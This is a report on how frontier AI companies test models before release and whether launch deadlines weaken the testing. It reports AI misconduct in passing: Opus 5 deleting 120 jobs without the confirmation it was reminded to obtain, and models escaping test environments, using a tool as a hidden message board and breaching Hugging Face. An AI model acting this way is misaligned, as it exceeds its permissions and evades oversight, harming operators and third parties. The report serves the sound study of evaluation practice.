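# Time and staff for safety testing at frontier AI companies, and how deadlines affect the quality of the results

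## How AI models are tested before release, and where the time goes

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, test each new model before releasing it to the public. This pre-deployment testing covers what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards hold. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run many of the tests themselves and give outside organisations early access to run others. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists the decisions that depend on the results: whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should cover.

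The release date often limits how long testing can take. Some testers told the news site Axios that they now get days where they once got weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). People in the field disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that deadlines make the results unreliable, while others think a short window can be enough for testers who have prepared well. Still others would place outside evaluators inside the company year-round, an arrangement called embedded assessment. Anthropic began one with the non-profit evaluator METR, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

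### What testers look for, and who they are

Tests of dangerous abilities measure how much harm a model could do, or help someone else do. They usually cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the automation of AI research. In a typical cyber test, the model tries to break through a simulated company network. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one such test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the attack has 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours.

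Testers study a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, because a capable model may decline to misuse its abilities and a weaker one may lie about having finished a job. Much of this work is now automated. In about 3,200 separate investigations of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, one AI model set up situations and another scored Opus 5's responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reproduces a case in which the model received a reminder to get the user's confirmation before deleting anything. It reasoned that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough confirmation, and deleted 120 jobs.

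Safeguards are measures a developer takes to keep users from accessing a model's dangerous abilities. They include training the model to refuse, and filters that screen requests and answers. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes a model from a system, which is the model together with its interface, filters and other components around it. The distinction matters when interpreting test results, because the same model can look dangerous with its filters off and fairly safe with them on. Testers switch the filters off to find out what the model can do, and leave them on when they want to see whether they can get past them.

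Company staff do most of the testing. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* and *Alignment* pages describe one team that stress-tests capabilities and another that checks that models stay honest and harmless. Companies also hire specialist contractors. For Opus 5, Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours attacking the safeguards and completed one of the set tasks, while 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models. They include non-profits such as METR, firms such as Apollo Research, and state bodies such as the UK institute. The US government has its own testing centre, CAISI, which is responsible for assessing cybersecurity and national security risks before public release, according to the Royal Australian Air Force.

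### One test campaign from start to finish

A well-run testing campaign starts before the model is finished. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the UK's AI Security Institute says its staff write, review and approve the experiments, and even draft the report, before they connect to the model. They leave only the final prompts and settings undecided.

The developer then gives the testers a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training. Training may continue during testing, so the released model can differ from the one they tested. For example, the UK institute tested early checkpoints of Opus 5, while Anthropic ran most of its own tests on the final one. Testers may also ask for a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse requests, so that they can see abilities that refusals would hide.

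Testers next connect the checkpoint to a harness, the software that gives it tasks and tools and records what it does. The developer's engineers have to open a connection and grant permissions, and according to Axios, researchers often share a single connection with a cap on its use. Mistakes at this stage can be serious. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems, and attributed them to a misconfigured test environment that let the models reach the internet.

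Once the connection works, the testers turn to elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. They rewrite prompts, adjust settings, add tools, let the model retry, get around its safeguards or train it further on similar tasks. This is slow because after each change a tester has to wait for a run and read the result before making the next change. The AI Security Institute also uses separate tasks for elicitation and for the final measurement, since a model tuned on the test questions would score too well.

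The main runs come next, and most of the waiting is for computers. Models answer differently between attempts, so testers repeat each task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt a trial. One test of whether Opus 5 could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser took 250 trials, five for each of 50 starting points. The UK institute allowed 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for a single attempt at one of its simulated networks.

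Staff then have to work out what the scores mean. Each trial leaves a transcript, a full record of what the model wrote and did. Programs and other AI models do most of the grading, but Anthropic advises test builders to compare automatic graders with human experts and to read a sample of transcripts by hand. In its guide to agent tests, it warns that a score of zero over many attempts usually points to a broken task rather than an incapable model. There are too many transcripts for people to read them all. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company searched that many records to identify four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet. Anthropic had first found such incidents by reviewing old test records, as it explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

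Testers who read through the runs find some that failed or succeeded for the wrong reason, and they can either repeat those runs or adjust the score. Anthropic did both when it corrected the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. On one version of a web-search test, it found three answers that the model had reached by an unintended route and marked them wrong. On another version, it found eleven, removed the leaked material and ran the problems again. Eight of the answers were still correct, so marking all eleven wrong would have been quicker but less accurate.

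After that the testers write up and check their results. In 2024 the AI Security Institute estimated that its lightest, fully automated tests took a few days to run, but one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. The developer compiles its own results and those of outside testers in a system card, which it publishes with the model. Senior staff review the evidence and decide whether to release the model, delay it or add safeguards. Some decisions come earlier, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model has to pass before the company's own employees may use it widely.

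A new checkpoint in the middle of a campaign undoes some of this work and spares the rest.

| Step | What it mostly waits on | If the checkpoint changes |
|---|---|---|
| Set up connection and tools | Testers and the developer's engineers | A quick check is usually enough |
| Elicitation | People and computing by turns | Prompts may carry over; extra training starts again |
| Run tasks | Computing and usage caps | Testers run them again, or argue that old results still hold |
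| Read transcripts, repeat failed runs | People, then computing | New runs mean new transcripts |
| Write up and check | People | Figures and conclusions need revising |
| Internal review and decision | A few senior people | They need to know which results are out of date |

Developers have to judge how many tests to repeat when a model changes during testing. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reported safeguard tests from an earlier checkpoint because, it said, safeguards generally work the same way across versions. That seems reasonable for filters that sit outside the model. The argument is weaker for the model's motives and its manner towards users, which further training can change. Anthropic noted in the same system card that Opus 5 was less condescending to users than earlier checkpoints were.

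### False negatives and false positives

A false negative is a test result that misses a dangerous ability or behaviour the model has, and a false positive is one that overstates the danger the model poses. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) expect wider access for outside testers, including more time, to reduce both.

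Weak elicitation, broken tools that stop the model from finishing, and too few attempts can all produce false negatives. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved one of the UK institute's simulated networks, an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. If the model's true success rate is 30% and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *k* attempts is 0.7 to the power *k*, which is 70% for one attempt, 34% for three, and under 3% for ten. A tester with time for only one attempt would probably have reported that the model could not solve it.

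False positives tend to come from careless scoring. For example, a test may count it as a success when a model finds the answer on the web, or breaks into a target through a different vulnerability from the one under study. Testers catch both kinds of error mainly by reading transcripts and repeating runs.

### Five things that "testing time" can mean

When a company says that an evaluator had two weeks, it normally means that the evaluator had access to the model for two calendar weeks. The number of working days is smaller, because that period includes weekends, holidays and days when evaluators lost their connection to the model.

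Tester-hours are the number of testers multiplied by the hours each spends testing. The 100 hours that Trajectory Labs spent testing Opus 5 could be one person working for two and a half weeks or five people working for two and a half days. These are not quite equivalent, because five people can try more ideas at once, while one person has longer to learn how the model behaves.

Model running time is the time the model spends on tasks, and it can be far longer than the testing window. Anthropic ran Opus 5 on ExploitGym, a set of 869 software flaws for the model to turn into working attacks, with up to six hours for each. If every attempt took the full six hours, running them one at a time would take 5,214 hours, or about seven months. With enough machines to run them all at once, the test would take six hours, though a tight usage cap might keep it from finishing at all.

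The fifth quantity is the time decision-makers have left to read the results. The Opus 5 system card is more than 190 pages long. Reading it at two minutes a page would take more than six hours, not counting time spent questioning the results.

In an invented example, a developer gives four testers at an external evaluator access to a model on a Monday morning, two weeks before the planned launch. Those two weeks contain ten working days, or 320 tester-hours if each tester works eight hours a day.

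- On Monday and Tuesday the testers get their harness to work with the new model, which formats its tool requests in a way the software cannot read.
- On Wednesday and Thursday they do elicitation.
- On Friday the developer sends a newer checkpoint, closer to the one it will release. The testers spend the day making sure that their prompts still work, and leave the main tasks running over the weekend. The run hits a usage cap early on Saturday and stops, and nobody notices until Monday.
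- From Monday to Wednesday they run the tasks, read transcripts and repeat what failed.
- On Thursday they write up and check the results, and on Friday the developer's managers read them and decide.

During the two-week window, the evaluator spent three days, or 96 of 320 tester-hours, gathering usable results on something close to the final model. The other days were not wasted, but better preparation or a higher cap would have freed some of them without changing the length of the window.

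### Why delays fall on the last steps

Suppose the model in the same example arrives two days late and the launch date does not move. The testers still need two days to connect the model, two for elicitation and one for the new checkpoint. If they also keep the last two days for writing and deciding, they have one day of useful testing instead of three. The delay has cut the campaign's working days by a fifth and its useful testing by two-thirds.

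This happens because the early steps take a minimum amount of time, while the later ones can be shortened. Testers can't skip the set-up, since they get no results without a working connection. But they can read fifty transcripts instead of five hundred, patch a doubtful score instead of repeating the run, or send managers a summary on the morning of the decision, and still produce a report with figures in it. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with short windows usually lack time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build custom tools and re-run failed tests. Testers can do some of the first three in the weeks before the model arrives, which is the purpose of the UK institute's advance planning. They can't re-run failed tests in advance, because nobody knows which tests will fail.

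Problems also tend to surface late. A tester who discovers in the final week that a tool was broken needs more computing, more reading and a revised report, with little time left. Some checking continues after launch. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. On 22 September, after the public had been using the model for nearly three weeks, the company corrected health benchmark scores that a misconfigured test had produced. OpenAI did not blame a shortage of time for the error.

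## The case that release deadlines make safety testing unreliable

People who think deadlines make safety testing unreliable believe that when a model reaches testers late, companies seldom delay the launch to make up the time, because a rival might release first. These critics include testers and former employees who have talked to the press, a few of them by name, and researchers who study how much access external evaluators get. They argue that hurried tests gave companies too little reason to believe a released model was safe, though few claim to know that one was dangerous.

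### From a fixed date to a weak result

The argument starts with managers who expect to lose customers to a faster rival. They choose a launch date for commercial reasons, and the testers have to work within it. People familiar with OpenAI's testing gave this explanation to Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times, saying the company was racing Meta, Google and xAI. Goldbach (2025) reposted the April 2025 article in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*.

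External evaluators are in a weak position to ask for a later release date. Companies give them access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. Chan thinks this dependence leads to both short testing periods and limited access.

If training overruns, or the developer keeps improving the model, testers get the model late and have to rely on tests they already have. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators given one to three weeks will find mostly obvious vulnerabilities, using basic prompts, public benchmarks and other existing tools. These tools work well enough when a new model is dangerous in the same way as the last one, but they can miss a new kind of problem altogether.

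In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version agreed with users and flattered them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI later admitted that it had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* treats the missing test as a sign that the company released the update too early. That conclusion seems to go a little beyond the evidence, since a company with months to spare can also fail to build a test.

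Testers who start late also have little time to repeat failed runs. Charnock and colleagues conclude that short testing windows lead to shallow elicitation and low confidence in the results. They assume that the number of staff stays the same, so a longer window always means more tester-hours. They rely on earlier reports by METR and the AI Security Institute rather than an experiment comparing short and long windows.

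Staff also need time to investigate doubtful results, since a strange transcript may be the first sign of something serious. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. The company's agents had earlier used a software repository tool as an improvised message board, and they later reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in that tool. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Nobody acted on them, possibly because staff lacked time or did not recognise what they were looking at.

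The testers then give whatever they have found to managers, who may have a day to read it. By then the company may have announced the release date and made promises to customers. A manager who wants to stop the launch has to ask colleagues to accept a visible and immediate setback because of a risk that the testers describe as uncertain. Hurried testing makes this harder because it leaves more findings uncertain.

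### Harm to the measurement and harm to the decision

Old tests, unrepeated runs and unexplained transcripts make test results less accurate, mainly by producing false negatives. Late reports and announced launches lead to worse release decisions, and can do so even when the results are accurate. Managers may not have time to understand an accurate warning that arrives the night before a launch, or they may understand it and go ahead anyway. Inaccurate results do less damage if managers know how inaccurate they are and add safeguards as though the model were dangerous.

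As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 100 out of 1,000 new models have a certain dangerous ability. Careful testing detects it in 90 of those models and hurried testing detects it in 50, and neither raises false alarms.

- Careful testing misses 10 of them and clears 910 models in all, so about 1% of the cleared models are dangerous.
- Hurried testing misses 50 and clears 950, so about 5% of the cleared models are dangerous.

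The hurried test and the careful one could both lead to a report that reads "we found no dangerous ability". Managers who give the two reports equal weight would accept almost five times as much risk after the hurried test as after the careful one. If the testers estimate how likely they were to miss the ability, and the managers have time to understand that estimate, the company can at least give the hurried test's result less weight.

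The distinction also affects what a company should do about the problem. More tester-hours or better preparation would improve the measurement but would do little to help a manager who receives the report an hour before the launch meeting.

### The launch of GPT-4o in spring 2024

The fullest public account of a deadline putting pressure on safety testing is a July 2024 Washington Post report on the original release of GPT-4o that May. Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper anonymously that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to hurry through a new testing protocol to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders.

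The protocol was part of OpenAI's "preparedness" work, which covers risks of catastrophic harm, such as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or many deaths. It included human evaluators, some of them biologists with doctorates, and outside auditors if the risks were high enough. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply the protocol.

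A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, described the preparations. In April he saw that time would be tight and talked to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that testing could start as soon as the model arrived. It booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, a new board that reviews a scorecard of risks and advises the leaders, to expect limited time to analyse the results.

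OpenAI invited its employees to a party to celebrate the model before safety testing had begun. The testers then squeezed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from staff. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. Many employees had expected the model to pass but were dismayed by how the company had treated its own protocol.

Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of safety work being rushed to meet shipping dates. Saunders had resigned in February, before the GPT-4o tests, so if he was right, the problem predated the launch.

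OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the launch had been stressful for its teams but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She said it had run extensive internal and external tests and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The preparedness representative said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its whole approach. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" he said. Held said the company had committed to giving the process more time in future.

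Both sides agree on the main facts but disagree about whether a week was enough. The dry runs probably saved testers days of set-up, and nobody in the article described a danger that the tests had missed. There is better evidence that the deadline harmed the decision, because the team itself warned the reviewers that they would have little time. The best point in the company's favour is that the fallback would have let managers act on an alarming result without cancelling the launch, although it would not have helped if a hurried test had missed a danger.

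### The Financial Times report of April 2025

Nine months after that promise, Criddle reported that OpenAI had shortened its testing further. Eight people familiar with the process said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate the latest models, down from months in the past. OpenAI hoped to release its o3 model as early as the following week. Some testers had less than a week for their checks, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One person testing o3 called the hurry "a recipe for disaster". The eight people described the newer tests as less thorough, with too little time and money for finding and reducing risks.

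OpenAI had committed to building customised versions of its models to see how far someone could misuse them. This means training a copy further on specialised material, such as virology, which requires outside experts, new datasets, engineers and computing. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said that without such tests OpenAI and other companies could be "underestimating the worst risks of their models".

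Readers could partly check this claim. The Decoder noted in *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* that OpenAI's safety report for a newer model, o3-mini, gave a result of this kind only for GPT-4o.

The other complaint was that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints and then kept improving the model before release. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice. The company replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched.

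OpenAI did not deny that testing had become shorter, but said it had saved time by making its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. It also said that there was no agreed approach to customised versions, that its methods were the best it could manage, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

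The dispute is therefore about whether the company was doing the same work faster or doing less of it, and the number of days spent testing can't show which. Replacing a month of hand-run tests with a night of automated ones may lose nothing, but a company that doesn't test the customised version of its newest model has no result for that version.

METR supported part of the story on the record. According to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*, METR wrote that it had "relatively little time" with o3, less than with the earlier model o1, and that longer testing usually gives fuller results.

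### How much weight unnamed sources can bear

Much of this evidence comes from anonymous sources. Their anonymity is understandable, since the GPT-4o sources told the Washington Post that they feared retaliation, but it makes their accounts harder to weigh. Readers can't tell whether eight people each saw something different or several heard the same complaint from the same colleague, which would make their accounts weaker evidence. Readers also can't tell how many other testers thought they had enough time, because satisfied testers have less reason to contact a reporter.

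Insiders may also know less about safety testing than outsiders assume. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether anyone had done it. Someone in that position can reliably report having had four days for a test but can't rule out that another team tested for the same things.

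Such accounts are therefore most useful for establishing concrete events, especially when the company confirms them, as OpenAI did with the one-week evaluations and the shorter timeframes. They are much weaker evidence of whether the shorter tests missed anything. The closest thing to direct evidence is a GPT-4 tester's statement to the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. If finding them required two months of work, a test lasting a few days would have missed them. But the newspaper did not name the capabilities, and a better-prepared team might have found them in the first week.

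### Testimony from 2026

Written evidence also appeared in 2026, when The New York Times reported on emails in which two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the article, which Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees said the company added no security measures. The attack on Hugging Face came some months later.

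Emails are better evidence than memory, and these show executives using the release date as a reason to keep going. They don't show that more monitoring would have prevented the attack. They also concern the security of the tests more than the accuracy of the results, though the two can overlap because a model that gets onto the internet unnoticed may look up the answers. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously but needs to improve faster (Yang 2026, for the Chinese site DoNews).

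After the attack, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It also delayed the release of its Astra model. So a company can delay a launch when it has a strong enough reason. Here the reason was a break-in at another company, which is much harder to ignore than a doubtful test score.

Staff at Anthropic have voiced related fears. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Researchers and employees said they feared that executives would put profits before safety. Their fears concern future decisions and don't establish that Anthropic has rushed a particular test. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us",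 and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to allow for more security work. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Former employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describe a different problem. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that one told The Verge that the company was "stuck in the catch-up phase", iterating fast without overtaking its rivals, and that safety was a "dead org" there. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, a former employee also said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Musk said that some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has since sued the company, alleging that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according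 to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). These are allegations, and competition plays a part in them. But if they are true, xAI's main problem was that its leaders did not want the safety work, and a later launch date would not have changed that.

Murati described a similar problem at OpenAI in a sworn deposition shown in court in 2026. She said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had falsely told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Her testimony concerns whether a review was required at all. Extra days of testing do little to improve the decision if the model never reaches the people who are supposed to review it.

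## The case that short testing windows can be enough

Developers who defend short windows see the days before a launch as the end of a longer testing process. By then the tests already exist, many of them run automatically, and the company has run them on earlier checkpoints of the model. The new model may also differ little from one the company has already tested thoroughly. If testers miss something, filters and monitoring should limit the harm, and delaying the launch has drawbacks too. Companies make different parts of this argument in their safety policies, system cards and launch announcements.

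### Ready-made and automated tests

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on catastrophic risks, in the same month that the Financial Times reported on its shortened testing. OpenAI wrote that it could now improve models with less new training and therefore release them more often, so its tests had to keep pace. It divides these tests into two kinds. "Scalable Evaluations" are automated and measure a stand-in for the danger, such as whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. "Deep Dives" use experts, laboratory studies or external evaluators to check whether the automated results are right.

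Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff decide in advance what score on each automated test would suggest a dangerous ability. They run these tests on every model the policy covers before release, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. If the scores stay below the thresholds, the group can clear the model without further testing or ask for more, which OpenAI calls a Deep Dive. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company's growing set of automated tests could keep up with the "faster cadence" while expert work continued alongside.

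This saves a lot of time, provided that the automated scores reflect the real danger and the thresholds are low enough to catch nearly every dangerous model. Deep Dives are meant to catch errors in the automated tests, but the group can clear a model on the automated tests alone. If a test wrongly gives a low score, the group loses the most obvious reason to order the Deep Dive that would expose the mistake. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, describes the automated tests as cheap and Deep Dives as rigorous but less frequent. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a "lower bound" on what a model can do, and says it allows for this when it assesses risk.

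Ready-made tests also stop being useful, so a stock of them can shorten the testing window only if staff have time between launches to replace the ones that no longer work. For Opus 5, Anthropic reused three biology tests, changing them only to keep them compatible with its tools. One is a virology exam on which human experts average 22%, and Opus 5 scored 59%. The exam is quick to run, but with scores this high it can no longer show that a model is safe. Anthropic plans to drop another of the three, about evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, because it doubts that designs that score well would work in a laboratory. It also called one of Mythos 5.1's results on influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because models now score too high for the test to tell them apart.

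### Testing during training

Anthropic says it generally tests several checkpoints and bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. If scores rise slowly and steadily across checkpoints, a final result that fits the trend needs less investigation than it would on its own. For Opus 5's automated biology tests, the company reported the highest score from any checkpoint, so one bad run was less likely to hide an ability.

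Early tests can also give a warning well before launch. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under its policy, a model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company reached this conclusion after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, nearly four weeks before it released the model. This is probably the best example for the developers' side, because a short round of tests found something important while there was still time to act on it.

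Starting early helps most with slow tests. When Anthropic had experts try to plan biological and chemical attacks with Mythos 5.1, most of them used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, which the company considered representative. Anthropic ran its automated tests for novel biological weapons on the finished model.

Results from an early checkpoint remain valid if later training doesn't change the property tested. A model's knowledge of virology probably changes little in the last weeks of training, but its behaviour can still shift, as Opus 5's manner towards users did. Testers can only find out whether a checkpoint was representative by repeating some of the tests on the final model, and they have less time to do this if that model arrives late.

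### Evidence from an earlier model

If a new model is only slightly better than one the company has tested thoroughly, the conclusions from the earlier tests may still hold. OpenAI applies this reasoning to small updates and to distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Its policy covers both if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Anthropic says it may skip its most laborious tests for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

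Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with a stronger model in May 2026 and did the same for Sonnet 5 in June. It went further with Opus 5 in July, running only automated tests of the model's chemical and biological abilities and leaving out expert attacks and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Anthropic said it did this because Opus 5 was no more capable in this field than Mythos 5, which was already in use.

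The automated scores did little to support that ranking. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, and slightly better on some tests, though it gained less from seeing earlier attempts at a task. Anthropic's main additional evidence was a small experiment in which each model planned a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early checkpoint of Opus 5 tried twice, producing 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

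Three runs are weak evidence for leaving out the expert tests. A better harness or more training might also have stopped the model from getting stuck, and the company had not tried the experiment on the final checkpoint. Small gaps in test scores are also weak evidence. When Anthropic later updated the software for the virology exam, Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, so the two changed places. The company said these shifts were not meaningful, which seems right. If so, a gap of three or four points can't show which model is more dangerous.

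### How Anthropic argued for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. Its argument about the new model's biological and chemical weapons risk starts with Mythos 5.1, which experts had tested at length. None of them rated that model's help as equal to a world-leading specialist's. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 might help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The model produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only experts would catch.

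Anthropic then reported that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of those weaknesses. It therefore reached the same conclusion and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 for general use. This argument is better than the one for Opus 5 because the company compared the new model with one that experts had examined weeks before, and looked at the faults that had kept that model below the threshold. Testers can check a short list of known faults fairly quickly.

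METR also drew on earlier evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on its knowledge of previous models, and added a few tests of its own. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks over ten business days. It called both assessments preliminary and focused them on AI research, and it said it had not tried to assess Opus 5.5's alignment. Ten days may be enough for a question that narrow, especially when the developer supplies most of the evidence.

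Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published on launch day, also called the new model "a major step up from Opus 5". That is compatible with the company's comparison to Mythos 5.1, because Opus 5 is the weaker of the two earlier models. Similarity to Mythos 5.1 in biology is also weak evidence about other risks. With its production safeguards off, Opus 5.5 refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison.

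Test results from an earlier model don't carry over when the new model is much more capable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its analysis that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A company therefore has to test the new model well enough to know that it differs little from the earlier one before relying on the old results.

Mistakes about the older model carry over too. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low, partly because it had given Fable 5 the same rating and saw nothing worse in the new model. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating to low because of the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, although Opus 5 itself had not changed.

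Several small improvements can also add up to a large one. If each of five upgrades is 10% better than the last on some measure, the fifth is 61% better than the original. Comparing each model with the last one that experts tested, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5, reduces this problem.

### How often policies call for a full assessment

Companies can test each release more lightly if they also carry out regular, fuller reviews. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes Risk Reports as well as system cards. The Risk Reports appear every three to six months and cover all its publicly deployed models, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The August 2026 report covered the company's models and actions up to 15 July. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 more than two months after that date, so it relied on the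 August report, updated by the new system card.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and European law, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model "similarly safe or safer" under the European code of practice. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. These exceptions save work on models about to be replaced. But the third relies on a judgment that the model is similarly safe, which is one of the things a new test would check.

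Anthropic's record contains some evidence against short windows. Its first policy set a three-month interval between evaluations, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) writes in its log of policy changes that the delay let staff refine their elicitation and led to "higher-quality evaluations". The company then extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and an interval between assessments is not the same as a testing window, but the company still reported that three more days improved its results.

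### Safeguards and monitoring after release

If testers miss a dangerous ability, it does less harm when users can't get at it. Anthropic treats its recent models as able to help people make known weapons, although it says it is hard to be sure. Because the matching safeguards are already in place, it considers the exact answer "less consequential". OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. When a company has already prepared for the worse answer, its testers don't have to settle the question by launch day.

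Staged release also limits the damage from a bad result. The public gets Fable 5.1, while vetted users can get Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions. For both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic also made its cyber filters stricter than it eventually wants them, so they block some harmless requests. OpenAI kept a fallback model ready for the GPT-4o launch for the same reason. For influence campaigns, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

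These measures help when the danger comes from users and has to pass through the company's filters, but they help much less when a model causes harm inside the company. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and filters on the public product would not have stopped them. AI Lab Watch also worries that models could undermine their own safeguards in ways that are hard to notice.

Safeguards also need testing. OpenAI expects that most releases will need few new safeguards and little extra stress-testing, which is reasonable until a more capable model can get around the old ones. Monitoring often detects harm only after it has begun, which may be acceptable for a fraud campaign that the company can shut down, but not for a biological attack.

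### The cost of waiting

A delay keeps customers on the older model, which may behave worse. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions, and better than Opus 5 at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. If so, each extra week of testing exposes customers to faults that the company has already reduced. Customers also pay more while they wait, because Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run on typical work.

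Longer testing also delays the models that cyber defenders use. Anthropic lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities with Opus 5 because this helps people fix their own software. If a better model comes out a month later, defenders have a month less to find flaws before attackers do, and the attackers may already be using a rival company's model.

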